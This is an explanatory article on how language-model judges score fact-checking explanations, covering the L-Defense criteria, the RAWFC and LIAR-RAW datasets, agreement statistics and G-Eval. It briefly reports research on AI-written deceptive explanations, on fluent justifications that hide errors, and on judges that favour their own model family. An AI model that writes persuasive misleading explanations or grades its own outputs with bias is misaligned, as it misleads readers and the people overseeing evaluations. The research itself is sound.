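# Automatic scoring of model-generated explanations for misleadingness, soundness, informativeness and readability

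## What does an automatic judge of explanations do?

Automated fact-checking software decides whether a claim, typically a politician's statement or a social media post, is true. Early systems returned only a label. Many current ones contain a large language model and also write a short explanation of the label, so that readers don't have to rely on the label alone. Researchers can pay people to rate these explanations, which is slow, or have another language model, called a judge, rate them. In fake news detection, the judge scores each explanation from 1 to 5, usually for misleadingness (how far it points away from the correct label), soundness (how valid and logical it seems), informativeness (how much background it adds) and readability.

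A fact-checking system searches for documents relevant to a claim, picks passages from them as evidence, and passes the claim and evidence to a model that predicts a verdict, such as true, half-true or false. In *Learning to Generate and Evaluate Fact-checking Explanations with Transformers*, Feher, Khered and colleagues (2024) also had their models generate an explanation, a text that justifies the verdict to a lay reader. Professional fact-checkers have already labelled the claims in the test collections, and researchers treat these gold labels as correct. A system's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the gold labels.

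Accuracy measures only whether the verdict is correct, and a system can give a good explanation with a wrong verdict, or the reverse. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that Labor Day cannot honour what workers have done for the country's prosperity. The system found the sentence that refutes this claim and correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refutes it. But it entered "supported" as the verdict, and an automatic check changed this to "not enough information" because it found no supporting passage. The result counts as an error when accuracy is calculated, although the reasoning was right. A correct verdict with a poor explanation is at least as easy to imagine, since a system that guesses among three labels will be right about a third of the time, whatever explanation it writes.

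Explanations do not automatically improve as systems get more accurate. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well raters can tell right answers from wrong ones after reading a model's justification. The raters, mostly language models, judged answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions. During training, the model Tulu3.1-8B gained up to 56 percentage points of accuracy on grade-school arithmetic, but the usefulness of its justifications barely changed. One training stage, which teaches a model to produce the answers people prefer, made some errors harder to catch. When raters had accepted a wrong answer before seeing its justification, they rejected it after reading the justification in 72% of cases before that stage and 60% after it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the more fluent writing removed cues that would have revealed the errors.

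Bad explanations also do harm. In the experiment in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people judged news headlines 14 percentage points less accurately after reading deceptive AI-written explanations than with no feedback.

### One claim, two explanations

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model*, used a judge with the four criteria to evaluate their system, L-Defense. A trained ranking module picks the ten sentences from news reports about a claim that best support "true" and the ten that best support "false". L-Defense then prompts a language model twice, once with each label and its ten sentences, for an explanation that leads to that label. A smaller trained classifier predicts the verdict from the claim and both explanations. The reader gets the explanation that matches the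 verdict, or both if the verdict is half-true.

The design of L-Defense in *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) rests on the assumption that the side that agrees with the truth will usually have more informative and sounder evidence, and that the explanation written from that evidence will usually be better. As a by-product, every claim with a gold label of true or false comes with one explanation that argues for the wrong answer, which makes the output unusually good material for testing a judge.

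One of the claims is that the US Supreme Court ruled against Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, on impeachment. The fact-checking site Snopes rated the claim false. It traced the story to a December 2019 blog post whose headline announced a landmark decision in Donald Trump's favour, and found that the post did not support the headline.

The explanation for "true" is that the Court has probably ruled against Pelosi on impeachment. The evidence given is that she called Amy Coney Barrett, Trump's nominee to the Court, an "illegitimate Supreme Court justice", which is taken as a sign of disagreement between Pelosi and the Court, and that she would not rule out impeaching Trump again to delay the Senate in filling the vacancy. Barrett was nominated in the autumn of 2020, most of a year after the blog post. The explanation for "false" is that none of the sentences supplied by the ranking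 module mentions a ruling on impeachment. Those sentences concern Joe Biden's stance on enlarging the Court, a hearing on Obamacare and a ruling on the president's financial records. L-Defense chose the explanation for "false", and its verdict was correct.

Suppose you had to score both texts from 1 to 5. The first is grammatical and orderly and gives several facts about Pelosi, but its last step does not follow from the others. Should its soundness score reflect that gap, the false conclusion, or only the impression it makes on a quick reader? The second text reaches the right label, but its only argument is that ten or so sentences don't mention the matter, and it never gets to the blog post. Does it deserve a 5 because the label is right? Do facts about Obamacare count as information if they have nothing to do with the claim?

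### The two test sets

The Supreme Court claim comes from RAWFC, one of two datasets that Yang, Ma and colleagues (2022) built for this kind of work in *A Coarse-to-fine Cascaded Evidence-Distillation Neural Network for Explainable Fake News Detection*. They took 2,012 claims from Snopes and used the site's own articles as reference explanations. For each claim, they retrieved up to 30 news reports through Google, then removed any that came from fact-checking sites or appeared after Snopes had published its answer, so that a system could not copy it. The test set has 200 claims: 66 false, 67 half-true and 67 true.

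Snopes uses more than three ratings, so Yang and colleagues had to merge "mostly true" into true, "mostly false" into false, and both "mixture" and "unproven" into half-true. Treating unproven claims as half-true is awkward, because a lack of proof doesn't make a claim half right. A good explanation of an unproven claim would make clear that the evidence is missing, but when L-Defense predicts half-true, it presents one text on what is true and another on what is false.

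LIAR-RAW, the other collection, draws on PolitiFact, a site that rates statements by American politicians. Its test set has 1,251 claims with six labels: pants-fire (86), false (249), barely-true (210), half-true (263), mostly-true (238) and true (205). L-Defense can predict all six labels but writes explanations only for "true" and "false", so if it predicts "barely-true", the reader gets the explanation for "false".

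L-Defense still makes many errors on both datasets. Its better version correctly classified on average 61% of the claims in each RAWFC class, so roughly four in ten explanations accompany a wrong verdict.

### From word overlap to a judge

Both collections include texts by professional fact-checkers, so the obvious way to grade a machine's explanation is to compare it with theirs. ROUGE and BLEU do this by counting shared words. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two texts share, as a fraction of the reference text and as a fraction of the machine's text, and researchers usually combine the two fractions into an F1 score. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words. BLEU mainly uses the fraction of the machine's text that matches the reference, and penalises texts that are too short.

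Measures based on word overlap, such as ROUGE, can score a contradiction of the reference above a valid paraphrase. Suppose the reference is "The Supreme Court did not rule against Pelosi". An explanation that drops the "not" contradicts it but keeps seven of the eight words and adds none, so its ROUGE-1 F1 score is 0.93. "No such decision exists; that headline was wrong" agrees with the reference but scores 0. *From Issues to Insights* (2026), on explanations of software problems, reports that such measures marked down valid paraphrases and missed the difference between a file limit of 50MB and one of 500MB. The survey *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) lists wrong names and numbers, which are often the errors that matter in a fact-check, among those that automatic measures do not capture.

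Comparisons with human ratings support the same conclusion. On LIAR-RAW, Yang and colleagues compared their own system with an older one, GenFE-MT. The older system scored higher on ROUGE-1, 23.08 to 17.14, but slightly lower on a variant that rewards words in the same order. Three annotators nevertheless ranked the newer system's explanations higher for informativeness, readability and overall quality. They saw only 40 claims and did not agree closely with one another, so this result is only suggestive. *e-ViL* (2021) has a much larger sample of 3,566 rated explanations of answers about images. Its best automatic measure had a correlation of only 0.293 with the human scores, where 1 would be perfect, and on one of its datasets BLEU and ROUGE showed no significant correlation. For explanations of why a post is hateful, *Chain of Explanation* (2022) reports that BLEU and ROUGE have correlations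 of about 0.3 with human ratings of informativeness and less than 0.2 with ratings of clarity.

Some newer measures compare meanings instead of words. BERTScore turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context, and measures how close the numbers for the two texts are. *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) found that BERTScore followed human ratings better than BLEU and ROUGE did. But two texts can be close in meaning when only one is correct. In *Pass or Fail?* (2026), which tests models on Greek school examinations, a completely wrong mathematics answer got 0.70 from BERTScore and 0 from a language-model judge.

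A judge receives instructions in ordinary language, usually with a definition of each criterion, and returns a score. It can work without a reference text, as ChatGPT did in the work of Wang and colleagues. This is useful for breaking news, when no professional has yet written an explanation to compare with. However, any facts needed for scoring that are missing from the prompt must then come from the model itself. If the prompt does not mention that the Supreme Court never made the ruling, and the model does not already contain that fact, the judge has to score the explanation without it.

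Some judges are smaller models trained for the task instead of general chatbots given a prompt. Feher and colleagues trained such models on crowd workers' ratings of fact-checking explanations. The models scored about 0.7 for contradictions and invented content on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures yes-or-no decisions, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect.

Judges also differ in how many explanations they handle at a time. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard terms. A pointwise judge scores each explanation by itself, for example from 1 to 5. A pairwise judge picks the better of two, and a listwise judge ranks several. Researchers disagree about whether pairwise judging is more reliable than pointwise scoring.

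### Three things a good explanation might be

An explanation can sound right, meaning that it reads well and its steps seem to connect. It can be right, meaning that its facts are true and support the correct verdict. It can also reflect how the system actually reached the verdict. People tend to treat these as the same thing because they mostly occur together in a careful human fact-check.

In the Supreme Court example they do not. The explanation for "true" is wrong, though it might sound right to someone who reads quickly. The explanation for "false" reaches the right conclusion on thin grounds. As for the third property, neither text records how L-Defense decided. The language model received a label and generated reasons to fit it before any final verdict existed. A separate classifier then produced the verdict from both texts, and there is no record of which features of them determined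 it. The problem is less visible with a single model, but it remains. Zhu and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 according to which a model's stated reasoning may not reflect its actual reasoning, and in the Labor Day case the reasoning and the verdict contradicted each other.

Researchers often call the third property faithfulness, but they also use that word for agreement with the verdict or with the evidence, so it means little unless one specifies what the explanation is faithful to. A judge that receives only a claim and an explanation is well placed to assess the first property. It can assess the second as far as its knowledge allows, but it has almost no information for assessing the third.

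### Measuring agreement

To check a judge, researchers compare its marks with human marks or with answers they already know. Four statistics do most of this work.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1. Pearson's version measures how closely the pairs of scores fit a straight line, while Spearman's measures only how closely the two sets put items in the same order. The two can differ considerably on the same data. For example, *What Comes Next?* (2026), a paper on story generation, compares BERTScore with a language-model judge across 32 system configurations and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.538 and a Spearman correlation of 0.704. Neither version is affected by a constant offset, so a judge that always scores one point higher than a human correlates perfectly with that human even though their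 scores never match.

Cohen's kappa measures actual agreement between two raters, with an allowance for luck. If two people each call 90% of explanations sound, and do so at random, they will still agree 82% of the time. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement and divides by the most that could have remained:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Kappa measures agreement between raters, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhu and colleagues had language models and students judge whether answers to mathematics problems were correct. With the answer alone and no room to reason, the models reached a kappa of 0.065 with the students, close to chance. Giving the models a short scratchpad for reasoning raised it to 0.481.

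Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement, and it works with any number of raters and with missing marks. On a rating scale, it can count 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. Yang and colleagues' three annotators reached an alpha of 0.37 for informativeness, 0.43 for readability and 0.31 for overall quality. When people agree this loosely, an automatic judge's disagreement with any one of them is weak evidence against the judge.

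Researchers can use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) when they know which explanations are good and which are bad. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with a tie counting as half. If a judge gave both Supreme Court explanations a 4, for example, that pair would count as half. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

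A judge's agreement with humans depends on whether one compares systems or individual explanations. System-level agreement means that the judge and humans rank systems alike by average score, while item-level agreement means that they give the same explanation similar scores. Suppose humans give three explanations from system A scores of 3, 4 and 5, and three from system B scores of 1, 2 and 3. The judge gives the first group 5, 4 and 3, and the second 3, 2 and 1. The averages match, at 4 for A and 2 for B, so system-level agreement is perfect. But the judge reverses the order within each system, and the Pearson correlation over the six explanations is only 0.2. This judge could be relied on to choose between A and B, but not to filter out a website's worst explanations.

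## What do misleadingness, informativeness, soundness and readability ask?

For the evaluation of L-Defense, Wang and colleagues gave each criterion a one-sentence definition and a scale:

- Misleadingness: whether the explanation "is consistent with the real veracity label of a claim", from 1 (not misleading) to 5 (very misleading).
- Informativeness: whether it "provides new information, such as explaining the background and additional context", from 1 (not informative) to 5 (very informative).
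- Soundness: whether it "seems valid and logical", from 1 (not sound) to 5 (very sound).
- Readability: whether it follows the rules of grammar and structure, and whether its sentences "fit together and are easy to follow", from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

A high score is good on every criterion except misleadingness. Other researchers have reused the definitions with small changes. *REFLEX* (2025), which presents another explainable fact-checking system, uses all four criteria. Its definition of soundness says "appears valid" instead of "seems valid", and its definition of readability omits whether the sentences fit together.

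### Misleadingness

The definition of misleadingness depends on a label, whereas in ordinary language a text is misleading if people come away from it believing something false. To apply the definition, a judge has to work out which verdict the explanation supports and compare it with the gold label. If the prompt doesn't contain the gold label, the score also depends on how well the judge fact-checks.

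The definition also runs opposite to the scale, since it describes consistency with the label, which is good, but 5 is the worst score. A judge that gives more weight to the definition than to the ends of the scale could therefore give a 5 to an explanation that fits the label perfectly. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), on training models to explain misinformation, has even riskier wording. It defines misleadingness as "the degree to which the generated rationale aligns" with the correct label, but 5 still means very misleading.

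Half-true claims are also hard to score. One claim in RAWFC is that a Harvard study proved that Apple purposely slows down older iPhones to boost sales of new ones. Snopes found that some updates do slow down phones with worn batteries, but that Apple says this is to prevent sudden shutdowns. L-Defense predicted "false", and its explanation was that none of its sentences supported the claim. A reader would wrongly conclude that Apple doesn't slow phones down at all, but would be right to doubt that a study had proved the sales motive. One could defend a score of 2, 3 or 4, and the definition doesn't help to choose between them because it describes only the two ends of the scale.

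### Soundness

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The L-Defense definition of soundness requires only that an explanation seem valid, and doesn't specify to whom.

RAWFC also includes the true claim that lions killed and ate a suspected poacher near Kruger National Park in South Africa in February 2018. The L-Defense explanation for "false" is that the supplied sentences discuss poaching in the region but don't mention this incident. The explanation for "false" in the Supreme Court example uses the same argument, but there the conclusion is correct. If soundness concerns only the reasoning, both texts should get the same fairly low score, since an event can happen without appearing in a handful of sentences. Silence may count for more in the Supreme Court case, because newspapers would hardly miss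 such a ruling, but neither explanation contains that argument. A judge that scores the Supreme Court text much higher is probably rewarding the correct conclusion, which misleadingness already covers.

### Informativeness

The information has to be new, but that could mean new relative to the claim, to what the reader already knows, or to the evidence that the system found. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* requires knowledge "beyond the claim itself", which is practical because the judge always has the claim. But under this definition, nearly any sentence that doesn't paraphrase the claim counts, including the ones about Obamacare in the Supreme Court example. The definition doesn't require the information to be true or relevant.

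The informativeness criterion is useful for penalising explanations that explain nothing. In *Tell Me Why*, Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues (2024) had language models explain verdicts on public health claims. One false claim was that the Obama administration had shut down Amber Alert, the American warning system for abducted children, because of a government shutdown. Llama-70B's whole explanation was that the programme was not shut down during the government shutdown. That sentence is consistent with the verdict, easy to read and hard to fault logically, so only informativeness would clearly penalise it.

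Invented background also counts as new information, so it can improve an explanation's scores while making the explanation worse. Suppose a system made up a detail for the Supreme Court explanation for "false", adding that the Court's press office had denied the story on the day it appeared. Informativeness would go up. Misleadingness would not get worse, because the text would still support the correct label, and readability would stay the same. Soundness might even improve, since the explanation would now cite a specific denial and not rely only on silence. A judge that spotted the invention could lower the soundness score, but the definition doesn't require this.

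### Readability

Readability covers both grammar and coherence, and a low score doesn't show which of them the explanation lacks. CofCED, the system Yang and colleagues built, explains its verdicts with sentences copied from different news reports, which may not fit together even if each is grammatical. Many of the copied sentences are also ungrammatical, because the processed reports contain base forms of verbs where the originals had inflected ones. One reads "Actually, the professor don't have a Twitter account." A poor readability score for CofCED therefore partly reflects how the text was prepared, as well as how the system selects sentences.

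Early systems often copied sentences into their explanations, so readability was a concern. *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* (2021) describes a way to edit copied explanations into more fluent text. By 2024, Zarharan and colleagues had dropped fluency from their criteria because most leading language models already wrote fluently.

### Where the criteria come from

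Researchers had people judge fact-checking explanations well before they had language models do it. In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) had three annotators rank explanations of 40 political claims on coverage (no important point is missing), non-redundancy (nothing is repeated or irrelevant), non-contradiction and overall quality. The annotators agreed poorly. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.26 for coverage, 0.18 for non-redundancy and −0.1 for non-contradiction, which is slightly worse than chance.

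A second task was closer to the ordinary meaning of "misleading". Annotators read a claim with an explanation and labelled the claim true, false, or impossible to judge from the explanation. For explanations by professional journalists, both annotators chose the correct label in 40% of cases and the same wrong label in 6%. For the better of the two automatic systems, the figures were 30% and 9%. The annotators disagreed about nearly half of the journalists' explanations, perhaps because they had to fit claims with six possible labels into true or false. Still, the task measures what readers conclude, while a judge's misleadingness score only estimates it. Atanasova and colleagues called this property informativeness, but it has little in common with the L-Defense criterion of the same name.

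In the same year, Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, tried to define good explanations formally. Their definitions use entailment: one sentence entails another (written ⊨) if the second must be true whenever the first is. For a claim C and an explanation with sentences e₁ to eₙ, they defined three properties:

- Strong global coherence: every sentence entails the claim (eᵢ ⊨ C for all i).
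- Weak global coherence: no sentence contradicts the claim (eᵢ ⊭ ¬C for all i).
- Local coherence: no two sentences contradict each other (eᵢ ⊭ ¬eⱼ for all i and j).

In principle, models trained to recognise entailment can check these properties automatically. Such models found local coherence in 52–55% of journalists' explanations, while five human annotators found it in 66% of a small sample. The models found strong global coherence in at most 9% of the explanations, and the annotators found it in 77% of their sample. Checking is difficult partly because a good explanation of a false claim should contradict the claim. Kotonya and Toni therefore counted such contradictions as neutral, so explanations of false claims can hardly fail the test for weak global coherence.

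Local coherence is more precise than "seems valid and logical", but it covers much less. The explanation for "true" in the Supreme Court example passes the local coherence test because none of its sentences contradicts another, even though the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

Wang and colleagues describe the four L-Defense criteria as "widely employed in human evaluation" and cite two sources. In one, Yang and colleagues had annotators rank explanations as good, medium or poor for informativeness, readability and overall quality. They define an informative explanation as one that contains a lot of "evidential information that contributes to fake news detection". By that standard, facts about Obamacare would not have made the Supreme Court explanation more informative. A readable explanation only had to be easy to understand.

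In the other source, *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), Wang, Hee and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful and also why it was not. They recruited 2,400 people to rate the tweets and the explanations. The criteria were fluency, informativeness, persuasiveness and soundness, each rated from 1 to 5. L-Defense leaves out persuasiveness and uses the same definitions of informativeness and soundness. Its definition of readability is the survey's definition of fluency with a clause about coherence added.

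Neither source had people rate misleadingness. In the hate-speech survey, researchers instead measured whether explanations misled people. People who saw no explanation rated the non-hateful tweets 3.16 out of 5 for hatefulness on average. The average was 3.64 among people who read an explanation of why the tweet was hateful, and 2.73 among those who read why it was not. With both explanations side by side, it was 3.14, almost the same as with none. The survey also reports that explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of tweets, meaning that their majority label differed from that of the people who saw no explanation. Some labels would have differed anyway, because these were different people and only three rated each tweet.

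The survey also suggests that the word "seems" matters, because people rated explanations for the right label as sounder in only one half of the data, the hateful tweets. There, those explanations averaged 3.70 for soundness, compared with 2.35 for explanations for the wrong label. For non-hateful tweets, explanations for the wrong label scored higher, at 3.49 to 3.14. The non-hateful labels are open to dispute, however, because some of these tweets contain slurs and one of the three original annotators had called some of them hateful.

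### Other sets of criteria

Several later papers replace misleadingness with persuasiveness. *Multimodal Fake News Video Explanation* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasiveness as whether the explanation is convincing. Its dataset, FakeVE, has human-written explanations for 2,672 fake news videos. The paper compares these with explanations from language models that were told the videos were false. Every explanation therefore argues for the correct verdict, so there would be little misleadingness to measure.

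Chen and colleagues told their annotators to prefer concise explanations and avoid unrelated topics, and the resulting explanations average about 50 words. The informativeness criterion, however, rewards background and additional context. *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025) offsets this with a separate criterion for conciseness. Six people scored the explanations because ChatGPT had written them and the researchers worried that it would favour its own text.

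Persuasiveness makes less sense as a criterion when a system has to find the verdict itself. The system in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) decides whether a video is real or fake, and its explanations are scored for informativeness, soundness, persuasiveness, readability and fluency. When its verdict is wrong, a convincing explanation does more harm than an unconvincing one, yet scores higher on persuasiveness. *From Cheap Fakes to Pure Synthesis* (2026), on AI-generated news videos, uses the same five criteria. Its published prompt includes the instruction to "rate the news video on one metric", although the aim is to rate the explanation.

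The criteria can also depend on who is scoring. In *From Manipulation to Mistrust* (2026), a language model rated explanations of misleading short videos for persuasiveness, informativeness and soundness. For 200 videos, human experts instead judged whether the explanation described the video accurately, used correct reasoning and reached the right conclusion. The experts had to check the explanations against the videos, while the language model's criteria are mostly about the impression a text makes.

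Zarharan and colleagues went furthest in replacing impressions with specific questions. They revised their guidelines over three rounds, and five annotators then spent about 250 hours on 520 explanations. Four of the seven questions are about whether the explanation repeats the claim, repeats itself, adds information that is in neither the claim nor the source text, or leaves out something important. Two more are about whether it contradicts itself or the source text. For the last, "suggested class", the annotator chooses a verdict from the explanation, much as in the second task of Atanasova and colleagues.

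| Source | Who scores | Criteria | Does any criterion refer to the correct verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (L-Defense) | Language model; people for a sample | Misleadingness, informativeness, soundness, readability | Yes, misleadingness |
| Zarharan and colleagues | People | Claim repetition, internal repetition, suggested class, internal consistency, external consistency, extra information, missing information | Yes, suggested class |
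| Chen and colleagues | Language model | Persuasiveness, informativeness, soundness, readability | No |
| *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* | People | Conciseness, readability, soundness, informativeness, persuasiveness | No |
| *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* and *From Cheap Fakes to Pure Synthesis* | Language model | Informativeness, soundness, persuasiveness, readability, fluency | No |
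| *From Manipulation to Mistrust* | Language model | Persuasiveness, informativeness, soundness | No |
| *From Manipulation to Mistrust* | Experts | Perception, reasoning, conclusion | Yes, conclusion |
| *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* | Language model | Misleadingness, informativeness, readability | Yes, misleadingness |

Scores with the same name are not always comparable. New information raises informativeness in L-Defense, but Zarharan and colleagues count it as a fault if it isn't in the source text. By their standard, half of the journalists' explanations contain this fault, compared with 38% for the worst model. Only 25% of the journalists' explanations had no extra or missing information and suggested the right verdict, while GPT-4 without examples in its prompt reached 77%. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 explains better than journalists, because journalists draw on several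 sources and their own knowledge, whereas the models were instructed to use only the text provided. That text was also a machine-written summary, so some of the "extra" information may have been in the original article.

### What the four criteria leave out

None of the L-Defense criteria requires the evidence to support the explanation. In the Kruger example, L-Defense correctly labelled as true the claim that lions killed a suspected poacher. But part of its explanation is about a man who was hunting illegally with two others when an elephant surprised them, and this is used as support for the claim. The label is right, so the explanation isn't misleading by the definition, and the detail about the elephant counts as new information. A judge would need the news reports to check whether they describe the same man.

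L-Defense also makes such checks difficult for readers. Its prompt explicitly allows the language model to go beyond the supplied sentences and to leave out which of them it used, so a reader can't tell whether a fact came from a news report or from the model.

The four criteria also leave out completeness. One RAWFC claim is that the Obama administration was to blame for the shortage of N95 masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Snopes found that the federal stockpile had run down in 2009 and was not restocked, but also that the Trump administration had ignored signs of a coming shortage. An explanation could report only the first finding, accurately and in good English. The misleadingness score might reflect the omission here because the gold label is half-true, but it is less likely to reflect an omission that doesn't change the label. Completeness is also hard for people to judge. The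 annotators for *Tell Me Why* agreed 71% of the time on whether information was missing, and at least 82% of the time on every other question.

Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) also wanted automated tools to explain the process behind a verdict and let them replicate it. They said so much about explaining the AI's uncertainty that the researchers made it a separate theme. The L-Defense criteria don't reward an explanation for admitting uncertainty, and misleadingness may penalise it. If the Supreme Court explanation had ended by saying that the available reports don't settle the matter, that ending would have described the evidence more accurately than "the claim is deemed false", but it would have been less consistent with the gold label.

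The four criteria also omit impartiality and actionability, which Kotonya and Toni proposed as properties for future study. An explanation could use loaded language about a politician and still get a 5 for readability.

Finally, none of the criteria covers whether an explanation is faithful to the model's own reasoning. Testing that requires experiments on the model itself.

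## How does the judge turn a text into a number?

To score an explanation, a program inserts it into a prompt together with the definition of a criterion, sends the prompt to the judge and extracts a number from the reply. Papers differ in the details, several of which affect the scores.

### A single scoring call

The prompt below is an illustration and doesn't come from any published system. It uses the L-Defense definition of soundness and a shortened version of the explanation for "false" in the Supreme Court example.

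> You are an impartial judge of explanations written by fact-checking software.
>
> Rate the explanation for soundness, meaning whether it seems valid and logical. Ignore grammar and style.
>
> Use a whole number from 1 (not sound) to 5 (very sound).
>
> Claim: The US Supreme Court ruled against Nancy Pelosi on impeachment.
>
> Explanation: None of the available reports mentions such a ruling, so the claim is false.
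>
> Reply with the word "Rating", a colon and the number.

The first line gives the model a role. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used a similar opening in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, where a model scored short machine-written texts from 0 to 2 for fluency and other qualities. The prompt in *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025), a paper about tailoring answers to individual users, also has a similar opening.

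The criterion and the scale come next. L-Defense describes only the two ends of each scale, whereas *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* describes all five levels of a scale from 0 to 4. A 3, for example, means that the answer agrees with a reference answer but has minor omissions. Such descriptions leave less to interpretation, but a judge may not follow them. Macocco and colleagues rated 1,200 texts using the same instructions as the judge. One criterion was whether a text followed its instruction, and under the prompt, texts that only elaborated on the instruction should get a 1. The judge gave a 2 to 176 texts that the human rater gave a 1, and most of these only elaborated on the instruction. One of them defined the word "belief" instead of explaining a belief.

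The inputs determine what the judge can check. In the illustration it has no reports, so it can't tell whether they really fail to mention a ruling. Lukassen and colleagues, who scored explanations of electricity forecasts, had a criterion for whether an explanation matches the numbers it is meant to describe, and a judge can apply it only if it has the numbers. Giving the judge the gold label makes misleadingness easier to score, but it could make soundness scores less accurate by encouraging the judge to reward a correct conclusion that the explanation doesn't support.

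The last line of the prompt specifies the output format so that a program can find the score. If the judge replies "4 or 5" or refuses, the program finds no valid score, and the researchers have to decide whether to ask again, discard the item or fill in a value. Macocco and colleagues had this problem with prompts designed to provoke toxic text, where the judge's safety restrictions often prevented it from scoring one of the criteria. A judge of explanations about hateful posts could fail in the same way. If the researchers dropped those items, the average would cover only the milder claims.

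Finally, the program averages the scores over all claims. The RAWFC test set gives 200 scores per criterion, or 800 judgements per system if each call covers one criterion. The average alone doesn't show how the scores vary, which would matter to a website that publishes the explanations. A soundness average of 3 could come from 200 mediocre explanations or from 100 excellent ones and 100 terrible ones.

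### What L-Defense leaves unstated

Wang and colleagues print the prompt that L-Defense uses to generate explanations. For the judge, they give the definitions of the four criteria and a temperature of 0, but not the full prompt. The 2026 paper on G-Defense, the graph-based successor to L-Defense, doesn't include the full judge prompt either.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Temperature controls how the program chooses among them. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, while at temperature 1 it draws one at random according to the probabilities. A temperature of 0 therefore makes the scores largely repeatable, but doesn't show how much they would change if someone reworded the prompt.

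The most important unknown is whether the judge received the gold label, because without the label the misleadingness scores partly measure how well the judge fact-checks. It is also unclear from the published information whether the judge saw the news reports, whether one call covered all four criteria, whether the judge reasoned before scoring and what happened to invalid replies. Another research group could use the same definitions and temperature, get different averages and have no way to find out why.

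### G-Eval

One widely used scoring procedure is G-Eval, which Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced in *G-Eval*. It has three stages:

1. The model receives the criterion and writes a list of evaluation steps. For soundness, these might be to find the conclusion, list the reasons given for it and check whether it follows from them.
2. The program puts the steps, the criterion and the text into a prompt that ends in a form with a space for the score.
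3. The program reads the probability of each possible score and calculates a weighted average.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the formula is:

score = Σ i × P(score = i), for i = 1 to 5

Suppose the judge's probabilities for the scores 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.20. The most likely score is 4, which is what a program would record at temperature 0. G-Eval gives a lower figure:

(1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.10) + (3 × 0.15) + (4 × 0.50) + (5 × 0.20) = 3.70

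A second explanation might have probabilities of 0, 0.02, 0.08, 0.50 and 0.40. Its most likely score is also 4, but its average is 4.28. The two explanations tie if the program records only the most likely score, although the judge's probabilities clearly favour the second.

The five probabilities may not add up to 1, because the model also assigns some probability to tokens that aren't scores. If they added up to 0.8 in the first example, the formula would give 2.96 instead of 3.70. The version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prevents this by dividing each probability by the sum of all five. It then divides the resulting score by 5 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, which turns 3.70 into 0.74. Since the lowest score is 1, no text can score below 0.2 on this scale.

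The method also works on other scales. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which is about harmful behaviour in language models, uses it with scores from 0 to 100. If the judge assigns a 60% probability to a score of 30 and a 40% probability to a score of 40, the result is 34.

Some companies that sell access to a model don't reveal these probabilities. One can estimate them by running the judge repeatedly at temperature 1 and counting how often it gives each score, as *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* does with 20 runs. This costs 20 times as much and is less exact. With the probabilities in the first example, the average of 20 runs would typically differ from 3.70 by about 0.24. That error matters when comparing two individual explanations, but much less when averaging over 200 explanations.

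A weighted average can also hide ambiguity. For the Supreme Court explanation for "false", a judge might assign a probability of 0.5 to a score of 2 because the argument is thin, and 0.5 to a score of 5 because the conclusion is right. The weighted average would be 3.5, although the judge assigned no probability to 3 or 4.

Chiang and Lee (2023) found in *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation* that the evaluation steps do not always bring the scores closer to human ratings.

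Lukassen and colleagues used G-Eval to score 660 explanations. They averaged the scores of two judges, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, to reduce the tendency of models to favour text from their own family. However, DeepSeek-R1 had also generated 180 of the explanations, and these scored highest. GPT-4o, from the same family as GPT-4, had generated another 240. Averaging would therefore reduce any favouritism but not remove it. Liu and colleagues, who introduced G-Eval, warned that such judges might be biased towards text by language models in general, and combining several judges would not remove that bias.

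### Does the average beat the most likely score?

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this on RewardBench and MT-Bench, two collections of paired answers in which people had marked the better answer. In one part of the study, four judges scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 9. A judge earned a point if it gave the better answer the higher score, and half a point for a tie.

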